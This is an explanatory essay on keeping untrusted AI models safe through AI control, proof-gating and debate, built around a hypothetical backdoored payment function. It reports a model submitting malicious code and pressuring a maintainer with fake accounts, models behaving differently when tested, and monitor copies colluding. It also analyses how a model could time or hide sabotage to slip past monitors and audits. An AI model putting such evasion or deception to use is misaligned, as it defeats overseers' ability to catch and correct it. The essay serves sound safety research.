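# What AI control, proof-gating and debate must assume to stay safe with an untrusted model

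## Untrusted models and safety in the worst case

An untrusted model is an AI model that its users treat as a possible adversary because nobody can establish that its intentions are good. Even a benign model is untrusted until someone can show that it is benign. Researchers have proposed several ways to get useful work from such a model without relying on its goodwill. AI control monitors, audits and restricts the model to limit the harm it can do. Proof-gating accepts only work that comes with a machine-checked proof. In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge. These schemes differ in what must be trusted instead of the model, which threats they withstand and how much useful work they let through.

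Developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, but AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models inside it behave as expected. Treating a model as untrusted means applying that rule to its everyday work as well.

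Suppose a company asks an untrusted model to write the transfer function of a payment service. The function takes a paying account, a receiving account and an amount, and moves the money if the payer's balance covers it. The model delivers code that works on most inputs, but the model might have written the function to credit the receiver without debiting the payer for one amount out of the 2⁶⁴ that a 64-bit number can hold. Ten billion random test transfers would have about a one in 1.8 billion chance of including that amount. A reviewer might spot a crude version of the trick in the source code, but a capable adversary would have good reason to write a subtle one.

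### What tests can establish about a model

The company could test the model instead of the code, and give it the job only after it had behaved well in thousands of trial tasks. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains the trouble with this by way of a stock trader who breaks the law and covers the tracks well. From outside, such a trader looks as lawful as an honest one, and more successful. (OpenAI added at the time that it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly turn to significantly harmful scheming.)

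*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the point formally. A test regime exposes a finite set of interaction histories, and the model's behaviour may depend on both the history and any cue that correlates with being tested. Suppose that two hypotheses, one on which the model is aligned and one on which it is not, predict the same behaviour on every history the tests can reach but different behaviour elsewhere. Every possible test record then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no method of analysing the records can tell them apart, however much data the testers collect within that regime. The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows directly from the assumption that such a pair of hypotheses exists, and Santos-Grueiro accordingly calls the result conditional. Evidence from inside the model, or a good reason to think that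 training seldom produces such an unaligned model, could still separate the two hypotheses.

More realistic tests help up to a point. Suppose a model is equally likely to be in a test or in real use, and its surroundings carry an amount of information I about which it is in. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any given behaviour can then differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). Even 0.01 nats (natural-logarithm units of information) would allow a gap of 14 percentage points. Testers can try to reduce this information. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real ones. Yet even a perfect simulation would leave the payment company exposed, since misbehaviour on one occasion in many billions hardly changes the probabilities. AISI acknowledges that its sabotage tests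 might similarly miss a sophisticated model that sabotages only when it is confident of success.

Current models do notice tests, and they sometimes behave worse in them than in real use. OpenAI compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with similar cases from real use of its coding tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seemed to depend heavily on what a model thought the test was measuring. Attempts in which the model guessed the purpose correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for attempts in which it mistook the test for one of resistance to malicious instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* therefore warns that test results can be wrong in either direction. At Anthropic, an audit of Claude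 Mythos 5.2 that looked at the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. These findings don't show that any of the models is an adversary, but they do mean that a test score, good or bad, doesn't settle what a model intends.

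### Planning for the worst case

Much safety engineering relies on average failure rates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. The paper adds that this rate may not last, because other drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

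The inference fails altogether with an adversary. The car's faults do not depend on who is watching or what is at stake, but an adversary can save its single failure for the most profitable transfer. The company can then learn almost nothing about its expected loss from a failure rate of one in 2⁶⁴ amounts.

Planning for the worst case means assuming that the model will choose the most damaging strategy available to it, and requiring a limit on the harm even then. A worst-case claim bounds the maximum harm over a set of strategies S, whereas an average-case claim bounds the expected harm over inputs drawn from some distribution. Worst-case precautions also hinder honest models, which have to work under the same restrictions as hostile ones. A worst-case claim is incomplete until S is specified, because two schemes can both be "safe in the worst case" but offer very different protection if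 one covers a much larger set of strategies.

### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists have studied experts who may be lying since the 1980s, in the theory of interactive proofs. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier accepts or rejects. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, define the two properties that the procedure should have, where each error rate ε is at most one third:

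- **Completeness:** there is a prover who, for every true statement, gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness:** for every prover and every false statement, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε_s.

A standard example concerns two graphs, that is, two networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that they are really different, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs differ, a strong enough prover always knows. If they are the same graph under different labels, the scrambled copy contains no clue, and the cleverest cheat in the world can only guess. Twenty-three rounds leave a false claim with a chance of 2⁻²³, about one in 8.4 million. (The verifier's random choices must of course stay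 secret.)

Soundness holds "for every prover", regardless of the prover's goals or ability. Completeness promises only that some prover can succeed, and the available model may be unable to produce a convincing proof or may withhold one. Only completeness therefore depends on the model's cooperation. If the payment company has a sound check, a hostile model can deny it a transfer function but cannot get a bad one accepted, except with small probability ε_s. Not having the function may be costly, but the company will know that it doesn't have one.

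Experiments by Shu and colleagues show how far completeness in theory can be from success in practice. They gave language models 100 tasks in which the statement to be proved was always true, so every failure was a failure to convince the verifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since superseded, passed 62 on average. In eight of the 40 tasks that required several rounds of interaction, it found the right method but still failed.

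Some forms of soundness are weaker than others. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) repeats the standard distinction between a proof, which is sound against every prover, and an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. An argument still gives worst-case protection if the adversary's computing power is within that limit.

The verifier matters as much as the prover. Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) instead assumes that each round misses an error with probability at most q. It bounds the chance that a false claim survives T rounds by qᵀ, which shrinks quickly as T grows, as long as q is below one. A language model acting as the verifier may not keep q below one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the answers that the verifier accepted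 were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. Soundness in such a system has to be measured for each task, and the measurement may not carry over to harder tasks.

### Three schemes and the range of their worst cases

A proof gate accepts an output only if a checker accepts a proof that the output meets its formal specification. For the transfer function, the specification might require that the two balances add up to the same total before and after, and that no other account changes. The model supplies both the code and the proof. The worst case covers every output the model could emit, because a correct checker rejects a flawed proof no matter who wrote it or why. The proof must cover all 2⁶⁴ possible amounts, including the fraudulent one, however rarely it occurs.

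AI control relies on monitoring and safeguards rather than proof that the work is correct. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitors, often themselves AI models, review what the untrusted model does, and how alarming behaviour triggers automatic safeguards or human review. To test these protections, testers play the adversary and measure how much harm they can get past them. The results cover every strategy within the ability that testers can imitate, but not attacks that only a more capable model could devise. Dalrymple and colleagues see this risk in all adversarial testing. However, control can be used on work for which nobody could write a specification, and it can detect problems that nobody foresaw. OpenAI has reported, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, that monitoring one long-running model during internal use revealed unwanted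 behaviour that its evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and strengthened its safeguards.

In a debate, two models argue about a claim and a judge weaker than either decides the winner. One debater might defend the transfer function while the other looks for an amount on which it fails. The judge could never have found that amount alone, but can easily check it once the debater names it. Debate aims for a guarantee that holds whatever strategy one debater uses, as long as the other plays well. The guarantee does not cover debaters who both play badly or who collude.

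Debate thus complicates the division between soundness and completeness. With a single prover and a reliable verifier, safety does not depend on the model's cooperation. In a debate, the judge relies on one untrusted model for protection from another, so soundness also requires some cooperation. The designers hope to obtain it through incentives, by training the models towards an equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its strategy alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to research on when the equilibria of related games correspond to valid proof systems. This correspondence has to be argued for separately.

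### Empirical, distributional and universal guarantees

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by the set of adversarial scenarios they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the cases somebody has tried. For the transfer function, an example is "it passed ten billion tests." A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, as in "it fails on fewer than one in a billion transfers of the kind customers made last year." That guarantee is useless against someone who knows the amount that triggers the failure. A universal guarantee covers every possible value, as in "for all accounts and all amounts, the total stays the same."

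Moon and Varshney place AI control on the empirical level, together with red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), because control protocols reduce the success of attacks without eliminating it. They reserve the universal level for their own method, which proves properties of the software through which a model acts. The ranking seems right, and a proof gate belongs on the universal level too, but the ranking reflects only one dimension of safety. Their theorem covers every action that the model can send through the modelled interface, but not effects that bypass the interface, and it cannot express properties such as truthfulness. A universal guarantee about a narrow property can therefore easily protect a company less than an empirical guarantee about most of what could go wrong.

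Debate has no obvious place in the ranking. Its intended guarantee covers every strategy one player might use, but only if the other player plays in a certain way. Whether real, trained debaters meet that condition has to be tested by experiment, so the evidence that a debate theorem applies to a particular pair of models is empirical, even though the theorem itself may be called "universal".

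## What AI control assumes when it relies on monitors and audits

Google DeepMind plans for its most capable AI agents much as a security department plans for a disloyal employee. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company's "AI Control Roadmap" assumes, for planning purposes, that a powerful agent could be misaligned and might try to evade oversight or smuggle out a model. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) points out that an agent could do damage far faster than a rogue employee and on a larger scale. But an agent usually has a narrower job, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an earlier account of DeepMind's methods, notes that a company can therefore restrict an agent's access more finely than a person's.

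Suppose the payment company's untrusted model now makes 10,000 code changes a month, and its engineers have time to examine 100 of them closely. Those 100 examinations are the audit budget. Another model, the monitor, reads all 10,000 changes and scores how suspicious each one looks, and the engineers audit the highest-scoring changes. If they find something harmful, the company discards the change and decides what to do about the model. DeepMind's approach allows for more layers, in which a monitor that uses little compute passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable one that uses more.

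To rank a whole month's changes, the company would have to hold them all until the month ended. If it can't wait that long, it can set a threshold score that about one change in 100 exceeds, and audit any change above it before release.

### Choosing a monitor

In trusted monitoring, the monitor is a model, usually a weaker one, that the company is confident is not working against it. Good behaviour in tests cannot justify that confidence, for the same reasons that it could not justify trust in the first model. Weakness is a better reason for confidence, because a model that cannot plan and carry out a deception is safe to rely on, whatever its inclinations. But a weak model may also fail to understand what it reads. The company needs a monitor weak enough to trust but strong enough to recognise sabotage by a more capable model, and if the capability gap is large, there may be no such monitor.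 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) still lists this kind of monitoring, by humans together with relatively trusted weaker systems, as a research frontier.

Untrusted monitoring uses a monitor about as capable as the model it watches, often a copy of it. This removes the capability gap, but the copy may share the original's aims and collude with it by approving work it should flag. To check for this, the company can plant changes it has sabotaged itself and see whether the copy flags them. The test is informative only if the copy cannot tell the planted changes from the original's own. Casper and Mindermann call the unverified alignment of AI overseers a core research gap and say that developers' rapidly growing internal use of AI for oversight makes it worse.

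They also warn against using the monitor's outputs to train a model, because this can make the monitor less reliable. The model may learn to produce work that the monitor scores as harmless, whether or not it is.

### What 100 audits can catch

Without a monitor, the company would have to audit 100 changes chosen at random. If one of the 10,000 changes were bad, the company would have a 1% chance of auditing it. The model would have to submit 91 bad changes before the company had a 60% chance of auditing at least one.

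Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, originally for arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban, when the other side may have tampered with them to make detection less likely. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version in which the violator can watch the inspector and count the inspections. If a violator who is caught loses nothing beyond the failed attempt, the inspector should make every possible set of occasions equally likely. Each of the company's changes would then have a 1% chance of an audit, and watching the engineers would not help the model. Waiting until they had used all 100 audits would also fail with a probability of 1%, because they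 might audit the last change of the month.

Waiting does help a model that has something to lose, because it can act without risk once the audit has been used. The smallest case has two changes and one audit. The company gains 1 if it catches a bad change and loses 1 if it misses one, and the model's payoffs are the reverse. In von Stengel's solution, the company audits the first change with probability 1/3 and otherwise saves the audit for the second. A model that makes the first change bad escapes two times in three, so its expected gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A model that waits makes a bad second change only if the audit has already been used, which happens one time in three. Its expected gain is also 1/3, with no risk of being caught.

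The company can avoid this problem by hiding its audits or by auditing each change independently with 1% probability. With the second option, the budget never visibly runs out, but the company must find time for 120 audits in some months.

A monitor improves the odds by directing audits toward bad changes. Let r be the probability that a bad change is audited, and assume for now that an audit always recognises a bad change. If r = 0.6, the engineers are sixty times as likely to examine the bad change as they would be with random audits. If the model's plan requires three bad changes and each is caught or missed independently, all three escape with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. But if the plan needs only one change, such as one that irreversibly sends the company's money abroad, it succeeds with probability 0.4.

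Control therefore works best against harm that takes many steps, as in von Stengel's example of a thief who must steal nuclear material several times to get enough for a bomb.

The figure of 0.064 depends heavily on the three attempts being independent. If the monitor misses 40% of bad changes by chance, a model that keeps trying will probably be caught soon. But if the monitor always misses 40% of sabotage methods, a model that has found one of them can use it repeatedly without being caught. Independence also matters when a second monitor is added. Two monitors that each catch 60% of bad changes will together miss 16% if their errors are independent, but 40% if they miss the same changes. Casper and Mindermann accordingly describe attempts to quantify the joint success of several control methods as a line of research. Because an adversary chooses its method, a worst-case claim must also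 set r to the catch rate for the method that works best against the monitor, which may be much lower than the average over methods.

### When the risk of detection deters

Inspectors usually hope to prevent violations as well as catch them. Nuclear safeguards are meant to deter states "by the risk of early detection". *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes this treaty phrase as the inspector's main objective. The risk of detection could also deter a model that cares about what happens to it afterwards.

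Suppose that a bad change brings the model a gain g if the company misses it and a loss L if the company catches it, while honest work brings zero. The expected payoff from an attempt is (1 − r)g − rL. The model does better to behave if this is negative, which gives the deterrence condition:

rL > (1 − r)g

Avenhaus and Krieger use the same expression, with different symbols, for the payoff when an inspection comes in time but may overlook the violation. With r = 0.6, the loss must exceed two thirds of the gain. With random audits and r = 0.01, it must exceed 99 times the gain. False alarms increase the required loss because they make honest work less attractive. If honest work brings a penalty f with probability α, the condition becomes rL > (1 − r)g + αf.

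Whether the condition holds depends on L, the model's loss if it is caught. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may fail to deter a country unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered consequences ranging from world opinion to military measures. It is less clear what a company could threaten a model with. Shutting the model down or retraining it is a loss only to a model that wants to keep running or to keep its present goals. For a model indifferent to getting caught, L is zero and the condition becomes 0 > (1 − r)g, which is false for any positive gain however good the monitor is. L may also be close to zero for a model that expects to be replaced next month.

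Deterrence also requires the inspector to keep inspecting. In a variant of von Stengel's game, the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, and the violator then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. Without the commitment, an inspector facing someone who always acts legally would have no reason to inspect. A company whose audits have found nothing for a year will probably be tempted to stop auditing for the same reason.

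The company can rarely know g or L. Avenhaus and Krieger note the same problem in inspecting states: in many applications, inspectors can estimate such quantities only very roughly or not at all. In several of their games, however, the inspector's best strategy against a determined violator is also a best strategy when the violator prefers to behave, so the inspector need not know which case applies. This suggests that a company should plan its audits for a model that nothing deters, and treat any deterrence as a bonus. With r = 0.6, the company will still stop 60% of such a model's attempts, provided that it acts on what it finds.

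### From detection to prevention

Auditors can miss a bad change even when they examine it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, where a test can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. If the payment company's engineers recognise 80% of the bad changes they examine, the overall chance of catching one falls from 0.6 to 0.48. A single bad change then escapes with probability 0.52, and three all escape with probability 0.14. L would have to be larger than g to deter the model.

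The engineers might well do worse than 80%. Few of the 100 changes they examine in a month are likely to be malicious, so they may get used to finding nothing, and good sabotage can look like an ordinary bug. DeepMind analysed one million coding tasks and found that most of the flagged issues came from overzealous agents rather than malicious intent, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. Finding these issues is useful, since overzealous agents can also do damage, but it gives auditors little practice in recognising an adversary.

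Detection must also come before the damage is done. In Avenhaus and Krieger's models with a critical deadline, an inspection after the deadline is no better for the inspector than one that misses the violation. In another of their examples, checking more seals per visit partly makes up for visiting less often. Inspectors of a spent-fuel store can visit on up to three dates during the year, and a final inspection at the end of the year detects any violation. To bring the expected detection time down to six months, they can visit once and check 84 of 100 seals, or visit three times and check 46 seals each time. A single visit cannot bring it down to four and a half months, even if they check every seal.

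The payment company may have only seconds to stop a harmful payment. A month-end audit may lead it to withdraw the model, but won't recover money that has left the country. The company therefore has to hold irreversible actions until they have been reviewed. It can release a change to a report's layout immediately and audit it later.

Some monitors can intervene while the model is working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that the company added after the failures of its long-running model. It follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately, and it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of its internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged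 all those they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging evidence about failures that OpenAI already knew of, but weaker evidence about how the safeguards would perform against an adversary, who would look for new ones.

### Measuring the catch rate

The company has no real sabotage from which to calculate r, so it has to ask testers to play the adversary and count how many of their attempts the monitor and the engineers catch. If they catch 60 attempts out of 100, statistical error alone leaves r anywhere between about 0.50 and 0.69. If r is 0.50, the probability that three bad changes all escape is 0.125, about twice the earlier figure. To show with 95% confidence that r is at least 0.99, the monitor and the engineers would have to catch about 300 attempts in a row.

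More attempts reduce the statistical error, but the measured r is a safe estimate only if the testers are at least as good as the model at finding sabotage that gets through. A company can meet this condition easily if its models are worse than its best engineers at writing subtle bugs. Once a model is better than those engineers, the company may need that model's help to attack its own defences, and an untrusted model has a reason to withhold its best ideas.

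### What control offers

Because control needs no specification, an engineer can audit a plan for moving a database or a recommendation to change suppliers. Control can also start with the models and staff that a company already has. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, with safeguards such as blocking or rolling back suspicious outputs, will be enough to prevent harm. Several properties that make today's models easy to oversee may disappear as models change.

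Reviews and false alarms delay the work of honest models, and the monitors use computing power. OpenAI's new safety monitoring added 20% to its computing overhead during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Whether control is good enough depends largely on how much damage a single output can do. With r = 0.6 and audits that never err, a bad change that would cost the payment company $10,000 has an expected cost of $4,000 per attempt, which the company may accept in exchange for the model's work. Limiting the model's access can keep many tasks in this range. The Decoder reports that DeepMind's roadmap limits access by granting agents permissions step by step as they show verified good behaviour. However, an adversary could behave well until it had the permissions it wanted. Damage from changes to the transfer function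 is harder to limit, because that function moves money. If one bad change to it could cost $100 million, the same monitor and audits would leave an expected loss of $40 million per attempt.

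## How a proof gate accepts or rejects a model's work

Even with monitoring and audits, the payment company faced an expected loss of $40 million for each attempt on its transfer function. A proof gate suits that function better, because the company can state precisely what the function must do. People first write these requirements as a specification, which the model cannot change. The model then submits its code with a proof that the code meets the specification. A checker, which is an ordinary program rather than an AI model, checks each step of the proof. If every step follows, the company installs the code. Otherwise, the code never runs, and the model receives an error message and can try again.

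Take the specification suggested earlier, that the two balances keep the same total and no other account changes. Call the payer's balance A, the receiver's balance B and the amount n. An honest version of the code tests whether A ≥ n and, if so, subtracts n from A and adds n to B. To find out what the model has to prove, a program works backwards from the specification through the code, replacing each balance with the expression that the code assigns to it. The requirement of an unchanged total becomes:

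if A ≥ n, then (A − n) + (B + n) = A + B

Computer scientists call this statement the verification condition. Because it leaves n as a variable, a proof of one or two lines covers all 2⁶⁴ amounts.

Suppose the model has written the version that credits the receiver without debiting the payer when n equals a secret amount k. Working backwards gives a separate case for n = k, in which the model must prove that A + (B + k) = A + B. This is false unless k is zero, and a false statement has no valid proof, so the model can't get this code accepted.

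Honest mistakes meet the same fate. On a real computer, B + n can exceed the largest 64-bit number and wrap round to a small one, which destroys money. The verification condition is then false for some balances, and the model must add a test for overflow before it can prove anything. (The specification is still rather weak, since a function that never moved any money would meet it.)

### Proof-carrying code

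Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built a proof gate for an operating system. It checks packet filters, which are small routines that applications install to select the incoming network packets they need. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system, but a malicious one could do great damage there. The operating system therefore publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It must never jump backwards, which guarantees that it finishes, and it must not change certain registers. Whoever supplies a filter must attach a proof that it follows the policy.

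The operating system works out the verification condition itself from the code it is about to run. This prevents an adversary from attaching a valid proof of something irrelevant. Changing the code nearly always changes the verification condition, so the old proof no longer proves it. If someone changes both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the new code is also safe.

The four filters that Necula and Lee tested had between 8 and 47 instructions. Their theorem prover, which they admitted was a toy, found a proof in five to ten seconds when it needed no human help. A checker of about five pages of code then checked each proof in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters needed no further safety checks and ran about ten times as fast as filters under the standard method, which interpreted each instruction and checked it as it ran. For the one filter whose timing they plotted,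 the faster running made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on their network.

A program working backwards through a loop would never reach the beginning, so Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, has the supplier provide an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. The verification condition then requires that the invariant holds on the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the required result when the loop ends. For a program that carries out the payment company's daily transfers one after another, a suitable invariant would be that the total in all the accounts is the same as it was that morning. The company can safely let an untrusted model choose the invariant, because the verification condition is false if the invariant is false or too weak to imply the required result.

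The consumer of the code still has to trust the checker and the policy, but the trusted part can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code that has fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, including the logic and the definition of safety. Finding the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee considered it one of the most serious obstacles to using their method widely, and for the next two decades people did most of this work by hand. Language models can now find formal proofs in large numbers, so an untrusted model can do the work that once made the gate impractical.

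### Why checking is easier than finding

Necula and Lee's prover took thousands of times as long to find a proof as their checker took to check it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle. A prover must choose at each step which rule to apply and what to apply it to, and most choices don't lead to a proof. If every step offered ten choices, a 20-step proof would be one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, but the checker would only have to check the 20 steps it was given.

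The formulas that program verifiers pass to automatic solvers show the difference most clearly. The payment company could use a solver to check whether any balances A and B and any amount n exist for which the transfer function changes the total. The solver treats each binary digit of A, B and n as a variable that is either true or false, and searches for values that satisfy a long list of conditions, called clauses. If it finds some, the company can run the function on them to confirm the fault. If it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, the company has nothing to run, so it needs a certificate.

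Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A solver claims that no values of x and y make all four true. Its certificate adds two more lines, each with a hint that lists the clauses to use, in order:

5. x (hint: 1, 2)
6. contradiction (hint: 5, 3, 4)

To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, but clause 2 requires x to be true or y to be false. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts x as clause 5. For line 6, clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 then forces y to be true, but clause 4 requires at least one of them to be false. The four original clauses therefore cannot all hold.

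The checker looked up the clauses in the order of the hints and confirmed what each one forced, without having to search. If the hint for line 5 had been 1, 3 instead, clause 3 would hold with x false and y true. The checker would find no contradiction and reject the certificate, even though the solver's claim is true. Philipp accepts errors of this kind because they block some correct answers but never let a wrong one through. Now suppose that clause 4 is missing and the solver still claims that the formula is unsatisfiable. The claim is false, since x and y can both be true. Every line that the checker accepts follows from the earlier ones, so it must also hold when x and y are both true, and no choice of lines and hints can end in a contradiction.

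With two variables, the company could have tried all four combinations. Three 64-bit numbers have 2¹⁹² combinations, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, and a certificate can be far shorter than a list of them. But for some families of formulas, even the shortest certificate of this kind grows exponentially with the size of the formula. An honest model may then be unable to show that its correct code is correct, and may have to write the code differently.

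Nobody knows whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which is the P versus NP question. A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that deciding whether clauses of up to three terms are satisfiable takes exponential time. It was refuted in October 2026, which the blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered under the heading "The Exponential Time Refutation". If search turned out to be easy, much of cryptography would be insecure. A proof gate would still be sound, because soundness requires only that the checker accept no false proof, and it would let more good work through.

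### From programs to the world

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed extending proof-carrying code to machines, so that a DNA synthesiser, a drone or an AI chip would act only when given a proof that the action complied with its specification. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that people can check its proofs without knowing whether it is aligned. AI systems would find the algorithms, write the code and construct the proofs, while people would remain responsible for the specification, with AI help.

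A proof about a DNA synthesiser, however, is really a proof about a mathematical description of one. Dalrymple and colleagues make this description a separate component in their framework for "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world model is right.

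The framework does not depend on how developers trained the AI or on whether anyone can interpret it. The verifier may prove that a violation is impossible or, if it can't, that the probability of one stays below some bound.

The transfer function needs hardly any world model, because its specification is about numbers in a database. Suppose the company also asked the model to decide which payments to hold as possible fraud, and wanted a guarantee that customers would lose less than $1 million a year to thieves. It would need a world model that describes how thieves behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can specify a set of things people might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the verifier must then cover every one. This is safer than a prediction, but if the set is wide enough to include everything thieves might try, the verifier may be unable to prove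 anything useful.

The world may be too complicated for any such description to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply to this objection is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound drops to 37% after 1,000 steps. An untrusted model may also choose exactly the actions for which the world model is wrong, so a bound on ε must hold for whatever the AI does. A record of accurate predictions under ordinary conditions can't establish that.

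They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible, since it would have to predict the world itself. But its predictions may sit inside a neural network that nobody can read, and people need a description they can examine. They argue more persuasively in their last reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can criticise them.

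The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a similar programme. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set out a path to a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's proposed actions. The programme has since changed course. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. AI has also progressed faster than ARIA expected, and the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, named a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading candidate for a demonstration. A firewall is fairly similar to Necula and Lee's packet filters, and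 it needs a far smaller world model than a power grid or a clinical trial.

### A proof for every action

So far the model has delivered finished code, but the company may also want it to take actions, such as answering customers' complaints and issuing refunds. There is then no single piece of work to check in advance, because the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one.

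*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a separate proof for each action. The parties write down conditions that must hold throughout the task. The model runs inside a sealed environment, the "Airlock", which controls its only access to the outside world. When the model requests an action, the Airlock derives the statement to be proved, as Necula and Lee's operating system did. The model must prove that the conditions will hold in every state the action could lead to, starting from any state consistent with what the model can see. The action is not carried out unless the proof is accepted.

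Suppose the company allows at most $10,000 of refunds a day, including bank fees, and the model has already used $9,400. It requests a refund of $500, on which the bank will charge a fee of between $5 and $40. The proof must cover the highest fee, which would bring the total to $9,940, so the request passes. A refund of $580 would fail, because the total could reach $10,020, even if the fee is nearly always $5.

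The situation may change while the model is writing its proof. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the Airlock takes regular readings and intervenes where necessary to keep the conditions true. Each request specifies how many of these control steps it can wait, and the proof must cover everything that could change during that wait. If the wait runs longer, the model needs a new proof.

In one example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel because the hotel pays the agency commission. The contract requires a rating of at least seven out of ten, and this hotel has no rating. The Airlock has no information about the commission. It rejects the booking because the agent cannot prove that the hotel meets the rating requirement, and it would also reject the booking if an honest agent made it by mistake.

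This design spares people from deciding in advance which actions to allow. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. It is easy to say that the car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. But the model has to find a new proof each time it acts. When the rule is as simple as a refund limit, the company can instead prove once that the software between the model and the bank enforces the limit.

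### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney take this second approach and verify the agentic framework, the ordinary software that turns a language model's output into file reads, tool calls and other actions. In the proof, the model is an "oracle", a procedure with no content that may return any value of a fixed type. For the refund agent, the type might allow three actions: look up an account, refund an amount to an account, or stop. The proof must hold for every sequence of these actions, with any accounts and amounts.

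At each step, the framework is in some state s and receives an action a. It produces an event e, which is what the outside world sees, and moves to a new state s′. When it refuses an action, it produces an event with no effect. A policy determines which combinations of s, a, e and s′ are acceptable. The company's policy might be that the framework never makes a payment that takes the day's refunds above $10,000. (Fees are left out here to keep the example short.)

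Proving this directly about real software is laborious, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of the framework. One is an abstract machine simple enough to reason about. For the refund agent, it keeps a running total T of refunds paid, starting at zero. When the model requests a refund of n, the machine pays it if T + n ≤ 10,000 and otherwise does nothing. T therefore never exceeds 10,000, whatever the model requests.

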